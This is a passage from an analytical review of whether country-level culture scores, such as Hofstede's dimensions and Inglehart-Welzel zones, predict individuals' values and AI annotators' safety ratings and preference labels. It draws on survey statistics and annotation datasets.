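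*The Pitfalls of Poor Psychometric Properties* (Spector and Cooper, 2002) answers three objections from Hofstede. He said that consistency among individuals was irrelevant to a questionnaire designed for countries, that the researchers' samples were poorly matched, and that the scales had to be reliable because so much evidence showed they were valid. On the first point, Spector and Cooper agreed that one must not mix the individual and country levels, but they had also reported the consistency of the country averages, which was not appreciably better.

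The study by Gerlach and Eriksson is a larger test of the current version. They used answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students, to calculate country scores on three of the six VSM 2013 scales. As the questionnaire's own manual directs, they measured consistency across country averages, using Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation r̄ between them,

alpha = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

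Alpha is 1 if the questions correlate perfectly and 0 if their average correlation is zero. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The third column of figures in the table comes from solving the formula for r̄.

| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Average correlation between questions, everyone | Correlation with official country scores |
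|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Across countries, the four individualism questions were almost uncorrelated with one another, and the power distance questions tended to correlate negatively. Hofstede says a national dimension consists of questions that correlate at the national level. These questions mostly don't, so his first reply can't be used to defend them.

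Poor matching of the samples cannot explain the low alphas either. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only female students aged 18 to 28, a very homogeneous group of 8,620 people, and the alphas remained far below 0.70. They also checked whether their samples were too unusual to represent their countries. Their country averages on a different measure, of how much people value autonomy, correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey. National differences were evidently detectable in these samples when the questions were good enough.

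The last column of the table is relevant to the third reply because Hofstede had inferred reliability from validity. If the new scales measured what the official scores measure, the two sets of country scores should agree. The highest correlation was only 0.28, for indulgence, so one set accounts for at most about 8 percent of the variation in the other. Countries may have changed since the IBM surveys, so Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with scores that Taras and colleagues had compiled from studies of the 2000s. The correlation for individualism rose to 0.41, which is consistent with some change over time, but for power distance it was only 0.14.

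They mostly blamed the questions. Only one of the four power distance questions resembles an original IBM question, so the validity Hofstede pointed to applied largely to other questions. That one, which asks whether organisations should avoid giving a subordinate two bosses, had by far the highest correlation of the four with the official scores, at 0.54. In a separate study across 47 countries, Minkov and his colleague Anneli Kaasa also failed to replicate the masculinity and uncertainty avoidance dimensions.

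The official scores may still be useful. The original scales had alphas of 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism, and later studies reproduced many of the differences between countries, although Gerlach and Eriksson note that journals may have been less likely to publish failed replications. They also suspect that the original alphas are high partly because Hofstede chose the questions after seeing the data. But a developer who surveys annotators with the VSM 2013 probably won't reproduce the official ranking of countries, and would have trouble saying what the resulting scores measure.

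### The case for studying countries as countries

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024) argue in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* that critics like these hold national dimensions to the wrong standard. They distinguish two traditions. Cross-cultural psychology studies how culture shapes individual minds, and typically looks for traits that exist in people whether or not anyone measures them. Comparative culturology, their name for the tradition Hofstede founded, studies how societies differ, using dimensions that researchers construct for groups. They call these dimensions "ecological manifolds", bundles of associated variables that together account for differences between nations and need no single underlying factor. They conclude that the two fields cannot use the same methods of validation.

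The Human Development Index, which the United Nations computes from life expectancy, schooling and national income, is a helpful comparison for Hofstede's dimensions. It is a reasonable way to rank countries even though it does not describe individuals. It would be a mistake to reject the index because the longest-lived people within a country are not always the richest.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a national dimension only because its questions don't correlate among individuals. It does less to defend the VSM 2013, because Minkov and colleagues still require the variables in a bundle to be associated across nations, and Gerlach and Eriksson looked for that association and found little of it.

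In 2014, Schwartz defended the study of countries on different grounds. He holds that a society's culture exists outside its members, who encounter it and respond to it, and that each person is a poor indicator of it. On this view, averaging many people's answers removes most of their personal peculiarities and leaves the culture they share. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* reports a related view, in which national culture serves as a "codebook" for everyone in a country. The researchers scored individuals on two national dimensions in a way that made the averages almost exactly reproduce the country scores, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.92. But individuals from different countries overlapped so much that the researchers also concluded that country scores can't be transferred to individuals. People with the same codebook may know the same rules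 about deference, for example, but differ in how much they like or follow them.

Neither defence supports inferring an annotator's preferences from a country score. On Minkov and colleagues' account, the score describes a bundle of national variables, so an individual annotator has no such score for the developer to estimate. On Schwartz's account, the annotator's values do relate to the national culture, but only loosely, so the culture is a weak predictor of any one person's answers. If individual answers correlated at 0.3 with national culture, each would account for only 9 percent of the variation in the other. Schwartz averages out individual differences to measure culture, but those differences are part of what a developer pays annotators to record.

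## How much of the difference in people's values lies between countries?

How well a person's country predicts their values depends on the between-country share of the variance among people. Any answer to a survey question is the sum of three parts:

answer = world mean + country's deviation from the world mean + person's deviation from the country mean

If B is the variance of the countries' deviations and W is the variance of the personal ones, then

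between-country share = B / (B + W)

Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if all countries have the same mean and 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer. Suppose answers to a question range from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for country means around the world mean and 0.9 points for people around their own country's mean. The share is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.10. Personal deviations are only three times as large as national ones, but variance is the square of the standard deviation, so personal deviations account for nine tenths of the total variance.

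### Estimates for Hofstede's dimensions

Some of the lowest estimates come from Hofstede's own data, where he put the between-country share at 4.2 percent. Gerhart and Fang (2005) reanalysed the data in *National culture and human resource management* and, according to Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, found that country explained only 1 to 7 percent of the variance in answers to the questions behind his dimensions.

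Shares this small can still produce the clear differences among countries in Hofstede's tables. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, notes that most older studies of country differences, including Hofstede's, concentrated on statistical significance. A difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and in a survey with more than 100,000 questionnaires even a tiny difference is significant. Gerhart also describes a much smaller survey, in which Nelson and Gopalan compared 288 people from the United States, Brazil and India on 16 values. Seven of the values differed significantly between the countries, but country explained on average only about 1 percent of the variance.

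Two meta-analyses of research using Hofstede's framework give higher figures. Steel and Taras (2010), in *Culture as a consequence*, combined 508 studies covering 2,115 samples and about 500,000 people. Differences between countries accounted for 18 percent of the variance in uncertainty avoidance, 12 percent in power distance, 8 percent in masculinity and 3 percent in individualism. Their abstract puts up to 90 percent of the variance within countries, but their estimate for individualism, perhaps the most famous contrast between nations, implies 97 percent. The later meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues, which covered 558 studies and 32 countries or regions, put 16 to 21 percent of the variance between countries on each of the four dimensions, and so about 80 percent within them.

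Both meta-analyses, however, measured variance among the means of whole samples, such as classes of students or groups of managers, rather than among individuals. Suppose the variance among individuals is 1, made up of 0.05 between countries, 0.20 between samples from the same country and 0.75 between people in the same sample. Averaging over 355 people, the average sample size in Steel and Taras's data, shrinks the last part to 0.75/355, or about 0.002. Country then accounts for 0.05/0.252, or 20 percent, of the variance among sample means, but only 5 percent of the variance among individuals. The meta-analyses are therefore compatible with Gerhart and Fang's much lower range, and the figures from the meta-analyses are probably too high for predicting one annotator's values.

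Taras and colleagues also grouped the samples by occupation, age and gender. Seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variance in power distance, whereas age and gender accounted for almost none. The researchers suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. If so, a developer who records only country, age and gender is missing occupation, one of the more informative facts about an annotator.

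But the evidence for preferring occupation to country is mixed. For masculinity, occupation accounted for 12.8 percent, less than country did. Taras and colleagues still preferred occupation because its F-statistic, a quantity used in significance tests, was higher, but Gerhart considers it a mistake to use that statistic to measure the size of an effect. The occupation figures also describe sample means, so they too are probably too high for individuals.

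The effect of a personal characteristic can also depend on the country. Steel and Taras found that more schooling went with lower power distance in countries with a lot of political and economic freedom, but with higher power distance in countries with little. They think schools teach whatever values the society already favours. A developer who hires mainly graduates might therefore find larger differences between countries on this dimension than a survey of the general public would.

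### Which attitudes differ most by country?

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets that measure values in different ways:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, answered by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, answered by representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, answered by representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries.

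Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values showed roughly the pattern one would expect if compatriots shared a distinctive national culture. The researchers considered whether people might have judged themselves against their compatriots, which would hide differences between countries, or might have had habits such as choosing the high end of every scale. They ruled out both as explanations for their results.

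Attitudes to specific topics can vary more by country than general values do. The average between-country shares below are from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which had 87,882 respondents in 59 countries.

| Topic of the questions | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| The economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

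The importance of family had an extremely low between-country share of variance because people value family highly almost everywhere. A low share can also occur without agreement. If half the people in every country favoured a policy and half opposed it, the share would be zero. Even for sexuality, more than two thirds of the variance was within countries.

These shares also depend on which countries a survey covers. Adding the European Values Study brings the total to 88 countries and gives more weight to the West. Across questions, the resulting shares have a correlation of only 0.60 with the original ones. A developer should expect a smaller share than the table gives if the annotators come from five similar countries, and a larger one if the five countries are very different.

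The wording of a question can also affect the between-country share. Gerhart notes that people vary more when they report their own values, as in Hofstede's survey, than when they describe their society, as in the GLOBE study of managers. People describing their society may all report what is typical, or even the national stereotype. Similarly, the between-country share may be higher when annotators answer "Would people in your country find this offensive?" than when they answer "Do you find this offensive?" The share for safety ratings of AI outputs needs to be estimated separately.

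### From a share to a guess about one person

A share of 0.10 is easier to interpret if we turn it into a prediction. We assume that a trait follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) within every country, with the same spread around each country's mean. If we scale the trait so that its total variance is 1 and call the between-country share s, then country means have a standard deviation of √s, and people within a country have a standard deviation of √(1 − s).

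Suppose one country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the world mean and another's is the same distance below it. We draw one person at random from each.

1. The two country means are 2√s apart, so the person from the higher country scores 2√s more on average.
2. The difference between the two people has a variance of 2(1 − s), because each person contributes 1 − s.
3. Dividing the average difference by its standard deviation gives 2√s / √(2(1 − s)), which simplifies to √(2s / (1 − s)).
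4. The probability that the person from the higher country scores higher is Φ(√(2s / (1 − s))), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below z.

For s = 0.10, the square root is 0.47 and the probability is 0.68. A coin toss would give 0.50.

A developer who knows nothing about a person does best to guess the world mean, and the typical error, measured by the standard deviation, is 1. If the developer knows the person's country and guesses that country's mean, the typical error falls to √(1 − s), where s is the share of the variance that lies between countries. For s = 0.10, the error is 0.95, a reduction of 5 percent. This holds even if the trait is not normally distributed.

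The table adds a third measure, the overlap, which is the area that the two countries' bell curves have in common.

| Between-country share | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher | Overlap of the two countries | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 62% | 11% |
| 0.31 (the average for sexuality) | 0.83 | 50% | 17% |

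The probabilities look more impressive than the reductions in error partly because the two countries are fairly far apart. If we pick both countries at random, the chance that the person from the country with the higher mean scores higher falls to 0.57, 0.60 and 0.65 for shares of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The reduction in error covers people from all countries, including the many close to the world mean, where knowing the country hardly changes the guess.

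In the example of the user struggling with a loss, the choice is between religious and secular advice, and religion is one of the topics on which country is most informative. With a share of 0.26, the probability is 0.80, and knowing an annotator's country reduces the typical error in the developer's guess about how religious the annotator is by only 14 percent. The guess about which answer the annotator prefers would be worse, since some religious people want practical advice when grieving.

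Real answers fit the assumptions only roughly. Answers to a question with five options can't be normally distributed, and opinion may be more divided in some countries than in others. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the country's true mean on the trait, whereas a published score for individualism or power distance is only a proxy for it. If the score correlates at r with the countries' true means, it explains only s × r² of the variance among people. With s = 0.10 and r = 0.5, the score explains 0.025 of the variance and reduces the typical error by about 1 percent.

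In GLOBE data on 951 organisations in 62 countries, Gerhart found that country explained 23 percent of the variance in the organisations' practices, averaged over nine dimensions. GLOBE's national culture scores explained only about 27 percent of that country-level variation, or about 6 percent of the total. The rest of the country effect could come from anything else that differs between countries, such as laws or labour markets. Knowing someone's country is therefore at least as informative as knowing the country's culture scores, and may be much more so.

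### Do differences between nations dwarf those within them?

Inglehart and Welzel, who derived the map of cultural zones, took nearly the opposite view in 2010, writing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". As evidence, they drew an ellipse on their map for the average standard deviation within countries, and it covered a tiny fraction of the map. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, reply that this would mean the populations of different countries overlap only slightly or not at all.

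Under the assumptions of the calculation above, if one country is one between-country standard deviation above the world mean and another is one below, the share would have to be about 0.73 for them to overlap by only 10 percent. That is more than twice the average for sexuality. Inglehart and Welzel's claim is more plausible for countries at opposite ends of the map. With a share of 0.31, countries two standard deviations above and below the world mean overlap by only about 18 percent, and a random person from the higher country outscores one from the lower country 97 percent of the time. So for some pairs of countries and some topics, country is a good guide to which of two people will score higher, but most pairs are much closer together.

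Magun and Rudnev had already tested the claim on European data, using Schwartz's values. The country averages differed by much less than two within-country standard deviations, so the populations overlapped a great deal. This doesn't refute the claim worldwide, because European countries resemble one another more than they resemble many countries elsewhere.

A map of countries plots group means, and a country can be far from most others on it while many of its people have quite ordinary views by world standards. Combining several questions into one axis can make countries look even further apart. Suppose the answers to each of ten questions have a variance of 1, of which 0.25 lies between countries. Suppose also that each country deviates from the world mean by the same amount on every question, while a person's deviations from their country's mean are uncorrelated across questions. When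 the ten answers are averaged, the variance between countries stays at 0.25 but the variance within countries falls from 0.75 to 0.075, so the between-country share rises to 0.77. Real personal deviations are partly correlated, so the increase would be smaller, but a combined axis could still separate countries much better than any one of its questions does. A preference label is a single choice, and in that respect it is more like one answer than an average of ten.

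Minkov and Hofstede defended national culture in 2012 with another comparison of means. They grouped regions by their residents' average values and found that regions of the same country often fell into the same group. Magun and colleagues object that this leaves out the differences among individuals.

Magun and colleagues instead grouped people by their own values. They took the answers of 61,299 respondents in 33 European countries to the 21 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and applied latent class analysis, a method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They found six classes. The largest, 38 percent of respondents, had no strong preferences among the values. All six classes appeared in every country, though in different proportions. Nordic and Western European countries had a more even mix than post-Communist and Mediterranean ones. On this evidence,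 knowing that an annotator is Swedish or Bulgarian changes the odds that they belong to each class but doesn't rule any class out.

Businesspeople's values are similarly mixed within countries. Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, sorted 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters by their work values, after adjusting for age and gender. If compatriots had similar values, most of each society's respondents should have landed in the same cluster. Only Austria's did, with 85 percent in one cluster. In every other society, the largest cluster held less than a third of respondents, and the 213 Americans were spread over nine clusters with 8 to 15 percent in each. The Austrian result may be a quirk of the sample, since there were only 104 Austrians and their cluster contained nobody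 from any other society.

*What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* helps to explain how both sides can point to real patterns. The researchers scored 44,000 individuals in 54 countries on collectivism versus individualism and on monumentalism versus flexibility (roughly, whether people prize a proud, constant self or an adaptable one). Individuals' scores overlapped widely between countries, even though their averages correlated with the country scores at 0.98 and 0.92.

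The high correlations are not evidence that a large share of the variation in values lies between countries. With about 800 people per country, the averages would correlate at about 0.97 with the true country means even if that share were only 0.02. Scores can therefore rank countries almost perfectly and still be nearly useless for telling their citizens apart.

### Has the share changed over time?

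Schwartz responded to the large variation within countries by locating culture outside individuals. Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, would keep the idea that people share values but look for groups other than countries that share them. On this account, values adapt to living conditions such as wealth, schooling and city life. People in similar conditions should therefore have similar values even if they live in different countries, and rich and poor people in the same country should have different values.

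Greenfield argues that the share of value differences that lies between countries has probably fallen. Globalisation has widened economic gaps within countries, while countries have become more alike because nearly all have urbanised, expanded formal education and adopted the internet. These conditions also encourage individualism, and people who prize individuality may grow more different from one another. American parents, for instance, have been giving their children more varied names for over a century. Greenfield suspects that Fischer and Schwartz would not have got their 2011 results a few decades earlier, and invites other researchers to test this.

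The IBM surveys are some evidence against this, because the between-country shares Gerhart and Fang found in them were already very low. But the respondents all worked for one company, so they are only loosely comparable with those in later surveys of the general public. The trend may also differ between values. Jackson and Medvedev reported in 2024 that values emphasising tolerance and self-expression had diverged between high-income Western countries and the rest of the world, while converging among countries in the same region. For these values, an annotator's country may now be more informative than it was a generation ago.

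## Do annotators from different countries label AI outputs differently?

On average, annotators from different countries label AI outputs slightly differently, at least when judging safety. Most of the evidence comes from Saakyan and colleagues, who reanalysed the eight safety datasets they found. They assigned each annotator to a cultural zone of the Inglehart-Welzel map by country of birth or longest residence if known, and otherwise by current residence or nationality. The table's fourth column gives the percentage of variance among annotators that the zones account for. The last column shows whether zones still improve predictions when the model already includes age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

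| Dataset | What annotators judged | Annotators | Variance among annotators due to zones | Do zones help beyond demographics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 living in the UK or US, born in 50 countries | 2.56% | No |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 379 born in 10 countries | 18.43% | Yes |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 born in 69 countries | 1.42% | Yes |
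| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 in the US and India | 7.61% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Possible hate speech | 505, of whom 97% belong to one zone | 1.72% | No |
| D3 | Possibly offensive text | 4,309 in 21 countries | 5.22% | Yes |
| CREHate | Possibly toxic text | 1,039 of 5 nationalities | 0.40% | Yes |
| Severity | 66 harmful topics | 1,416 in 8 countries | 3.26% | Yes |

Only the first four datasets contain AI outputs.

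### How much do cultural zones explain?

Two safety ratings can differ because one item is worse than the other or because one annotator is stricter than the other. The multilevel model that Saakyan and colleagues used separates these:

rating = overall mean + annotator's strictness + item's severity + remainder

They fitted this model to each dataset, then added a term for the annotator's zone. They used a likelihood ratio test to check whether the added term improved the model's fit to the ratings by more than chance would explain. It did in six of the eight datasets.

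Zones might merely stand in for demographics, for example if the annotators from one zone happen to be younger. The researchers therefore also added zones to a model that already contained the demographic terms. The fit again improved in six datasets, this time including CREHate but not DIVE. All of DIVE's annotators live in the UK or the US, where ethnicity and country of birth overlap heavily, so zones probably added little to the demographic terms.

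Across the eight datasets, zones accounted for an average of only 5.08 percent of the variance in strictness, about the same as demographics, at 5.25 percent. Without CulturalFrames, the average for zones falls to 3.2 percent. In that dataset, annotators from each country rated a different set of images, so a country's annotators may appear strict only because their images were worse. The true between-country share could be somewhat higher than these figures, because a zone groups countries that may differ from one another.

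*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) examines how closely language models' values match those of individual Europeans in survey data. On one set of questions, country alone explained at least as much of the variation as 15 socio-demographic factors combined, but how much it explained depended heavily on the questions asked.

Demographic differences in ratings can also vary by country. In D3, women in the English-speaking zone rated texts 0.26 points more offensive than men did, whereas women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive than men did. D3 was the only dataset in which Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence of interactions between zone and demographics, but it was the largest and the only one with balanced age and gender in each zone.

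They replaced the zones with each country's scores on the map's two axes, which are national culture scores. The scores fitted the ratings better than the zones did in DIVE, CREHate and Severity, and worse in D3, CulturalFrames and PRISM. In PRISM, the scores had no detectable relation to the safety ratings. So even where an annotator's origin is related to their ratings, a developer can't count on the published scores to capture that relationship.

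### Why a certain difference can say so little about one annotator

D3 has the most ratings of the eight datasets, and it provides very strong evidence that its zones differ. Annotators in the African-Islamic zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average than those in the English-speaking zone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.36. But, as in the IBM surveys, a well-established difference between averages can still be small compared with the differences among people. Within a zone, annotators' strictness in D3 has a standard deviation of about 0.64 points, about twice the gap between these two zones. Having four times as many annotators would make the confidence interval about half as wide but would not reduce this standard deviation.

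The African-Islamic and Confucian zones are the farthest apart in D3, with averages that differ by 0.49 points. If strictness is normally distributed and we draw one annotator from each zone, the annotator from the African-Islamic zone is the stricter of the two about 71 percent of the time. For their ratings of one text, the figure drops to about 61 percent, because a single rating also contains the remainder, which has a larger variance than strictness.

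Knowing an annotator's zone also does little to improve a guess about their strictness. It reduces the typical error by 2.6 percent in D3, 0.7 percent in PRISM and less than 10 percent even in CulturalFrames. Saakyan and colleagues themselves warn that data on geographic differences could lead people to commit the ecological fallacy.

However, the zone term captures only whether annotators from a zone are stricter or more lenient overall. If annotators in one zone object strongly to blasphemy but barely to homophobia, and annotators in another do the reverse, the two zones could have the same average strictness. The model would then attribute none of the variance to zone, and the disagreement would be counted in the remainder, which makes up more than half of the variance in D3.

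In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), a study of sexism labels, differences between tweets accounted for 92 percent of the variance. But annotators from Africa were much less likely than others to call a tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06. If the comparison group had a 50 percent chance of labelling a tweet sexist, an African annotator would have about a 6 percent chance. In D3, annotators from the African-Islamic zone gave the highest ratings for offensiveness. The zone isn't the same as the continent and the tasks differ, but a developer who had seen only one of these datasets would have guessed wrongly about the other.

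### Do some items offend only one part of the map?

To find disagreements about particular items, Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants by whether a country leans traditional or secular and towards survival or self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if annotators from exactly one quadrant would judge it unsafe. One such item, from D3, is a comment that begins "Disgusting!" and attacks the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expression countries rated it unsafe, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. Another item, from CREHate, is a post praising Uganda's fight against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 annotators from secular, self-expression countries rated it harmful, compared with one of five from secular, survival countries.

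Few items divide annotators so neatly, so the researchers calculate a score:

1. For each quadrant, they count the annotators who rated the item and how many of them rated it unsafe. A quadrant needs at least three annotators, who mustn't all share the same gender or age group (or, in DIVE and Severity, ethnicity).
2. They treat every possible rate of "unsafe" ratings in the quadrant as equally likely beforehand and update on the count. This gives a probability, H, that a majority in the quadrant would consider the item unsafe.
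3. They multiply one quadrant's H by (1 − H) for each of the other quadrants. The product is the probability that only that quadrant would consider the item unsafe.
4. They flag the item if the product is above 0.5 for one of the quadrants.

For the comment about the Church, those two groups alone give a score of 0.98. But suppose two quadrants have three annotators each, and all three in the first rate an item unsafe, while only one in the second does. Then H is 0.94 and 0.31 respectively, and the score is 0.94 × 0.69 = 0.64. That is high enough to flag the item, but the flag could disappear if one annotator changed their rating.

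At a threshold of 0.5, the method flags 10.9 percent of items in D3, 11.1 percent in CREHate, 13.1 percent in DICES-990 and 13.9 percent in DIVE. It flags only 3.0 percent in Severity, and one item out of nine in NLPositionality. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the average across datasets from 10.5 to 3.4 percent, and raising it to 0.9 reduces the average to 0.4 percent.

The 10 percent rate that Saakyan and colleagues calculated is a share of all items with enough annotators, including the safe ones, although their conclusion says that a lack of geographic diversity could lead developers to miss about 10 percent of unsafe items. The rate also adds together the items that developers would miss by leaving out each quadrant in turn, and a real pool might lack only one. In D3, developers who left out the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 of 4,453 items (6.5 percent), or about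 11 percent of the items that annotators in that quadrant consider unsafe. Developers who left out the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 12 items.

A more serious problem is that chance alone can produce flags. Suppose there are two groups of annotators with no cultural difference whatever, so that everyone has the same probability of rating an item unsafe. Applying the score to every possible outcome gives these rates:

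| Probability that an annotator rates the item unsafe | Flagged by chance, two groups of 3 | Flagged by chance, two groups of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 28% |
| 30% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

Two groups of 13 have 26 annotators in total, the average for an item in CREHate. Larger groups reduce chance disagreement on items where most people agree, but not on items that split annotators evenly, where one group will often fall just above half and the other just below. Chance could therefore easily produce a disagreement rate of 10 percent if the dataset contains many contentious items, as safety datasets usually do.

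The obvious check is to shuffle the annotators randomly among the quadrants, recompute the scores and see how many items the method still flags. Saakyan and colleagues don't report doing this. Their results contain a hint that some of the flags aren't due to chance. In D3, nearly all items have enough annotators from both the traditional, survival quadrant and the secular, self-expression quadrant, so chance alone should produce about as many flags for one as for the other. But the method flagged 289 items as unsafe only to the former and 126 as unsafe only to the latter. The ratio is larger in DICES-990, at 107 to 23.

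DICES-990 is also informative because it has 52 annotators per item on average. Suppose they were split equally between two quadrants, and 18 of 26 in one but only 8 of 26 in the other rated an item unsafe. The item would score about 0.95, and only 1.3 percent of the items in DICES-990 score above 0.9. So there probably are items that most annotators in one quadrant rate unsafe and most in another do not, but clear cases look rare, and even then some annotators agree with the other quadrant's majority.

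### Can language models reproduce the quadrants' judgements?

If models could predict how annotators from each quadrant would rate an item, a developer might use them to supply the missing quadrants' ratings. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to predict whether each quadrant would consider an item unsafe. They also asked Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to imitate annotators from the four quadrants. The baseline was a rule that always answers "unsafe".

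The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four quadrants. On D3, no model clearly beat the rule for the secular, survival quadrant or the traditional, self-expression quadrant. The models were small, and the two prompted ones ran at low reasoning effort, so the strongest current models might do better. Any model's performance is also limited because the target is sometimes the majority view of three people, and another three could easily have had a different majority view.

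The trained models did slightly better at an easier task, telling culturally sensitive items in D3 apart from items that all quadrants considered safe. Gemma's F1 score, which combines the share of sensitive items it finds with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive". Saakyan and colleagues suggest using such a model to decide which items most need human annotators from several cultures. That seems reasonable, but the ability did not transfer from D3 to CREHate or DICES-990.

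### What about preference labels?

There is less evidence on preference labels than on safety ratings. Safety ratings don't show how much preference labels differ by country, because two annotators can agree that both answers to a question are harmless and still prefer different ones.

PRISM has the widest geographic spread. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries through Prolific. They sampled 300 people each in the UK and the US and ran 33 smaller country studies elsewhere. Each participant started conversations on topics they chose, and up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and these ratings can be converted into preference labels.

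The models' overall ranking changed with the participants' region. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, LLaMA-7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also differed considerably on which of the top ten models was best. Few countries other than the UK and US have enough participants for a separate analysis. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) divided PRISM by country and listed seven with many preference pairs: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

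People within a single country also disagree. In the US sample, the model with the broadest appeal would win only 45 percent of the time against three others. Kirk and colleagues also looked at participants who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists, and found that preferences still differed from person to person.

Three features of PRISM make its country differences hard to interpret:

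- **Topic.** Participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did, and some models do better on controversial subjects than others. Kirk and colleagues compared models on a subset with equal numbers of neutral, values-related and controversial conversations, but the questions within each type still varied. This affects the safety ratings too. In the analysis by Saakyan and colleagues, controversial conversations scored 6 points worse on a 100-point scale than neutral ones. The largest gap between the English-speaking zone and any other was 7 points. Since each annotator rated only their own conversations, the model had no separate term for the item.
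- **Who signs up.** The sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English and does paid tasks online. An English-speaking crowdworker in Mexico may have more in common with one in Canada than the average Mexican has with the average Canadian, which would make the countries look more alike than they are.
- **Similar answers.** Zhang and colleagues found that when a model writes four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, the set includes a traditional one only about 15 percent of the time. People who disagree about tradition can't show it if all the answers are secular.

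The Community Alignment dataset solves some of these problems. Its 3,603 annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the researchers prompted the model to write answers that expressed different values. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so annotators who saw the same answers can be compared, which PRISM doesn't allow because each of its prompts has only one annotator. But 66 percent of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, and language and country largely coincide. If Indian annotators reject an answer that French annotators like, the reason could be their values or a clumsy sentence in Hindi. Annotators also joined through a labelling platform that paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on education and country, so the people it attracted may have differed in more than nationality.

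*PALMs* (2026) translates everything in this dataset into English and trains a separate model on each country's part. Translation removes one difference between the training sets, but it can't undo the effect of language on the labels, because the annotators judged the original wording. A response in awkward Hindi may become fluent English but keep its original label.

Newer collections do not yet fill the gap. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built *PLURAL*, a set of about 500,000 preference examples for 20 countries, from survey answers, so the examples can't show how annotators in those countries choose. They also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of the models' answers better represented their national values, but a person can recognise a typical Japanese answer without preferring it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) has preferences from the US and the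 UK, but breaks them down by age, ethnicity and politics separately in each country because the two populations and political systems differ.

The best evidence on preferences is the YouGov survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before building their dataset. The prompts came from one set of 60 and the 15,000 participants were nationally representative, so the survey avoids differences in topic and most differences in who signs up. For every prompt on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, the researchers scored each choice 1 if the answer was secular (or self-expressive), 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional (or survival-oriented), then averaged each person's scores on each axis. These axes summarise the main ways countries differ in the World Values Survey, so a large effect of country on everyday preference labels should have shown up here. The researchers report that the axes did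 not account for significant variation across the five countries.

Some of the wide variation within each country must be noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned the two axes, or around seven per axis if they were evenly divided. If everyone picked at random among the three kinds of answer, their averages over seven choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. The spread among people's scores therefore overstates how much their preferences differ. But this noise nearly disappears when averaged over the roughly 3,000 participants in each country, so it can't explain why the countries looked so similar.

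Language could still be a confounder, since participants read the answers in their local languages, but it would hide real differences between countries only if its effects cancelled them on both axes. The choice of prompts is a likelier reason for caution, because they covered everyday uses such as travel recommendations and help with writing. Attitudes to religion and sexuality vary much more between countries than most other attitudes, and preference labels on those subjects might vary more too.

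## Can an annotator's country or value questionnaire predict that annotator's choices?

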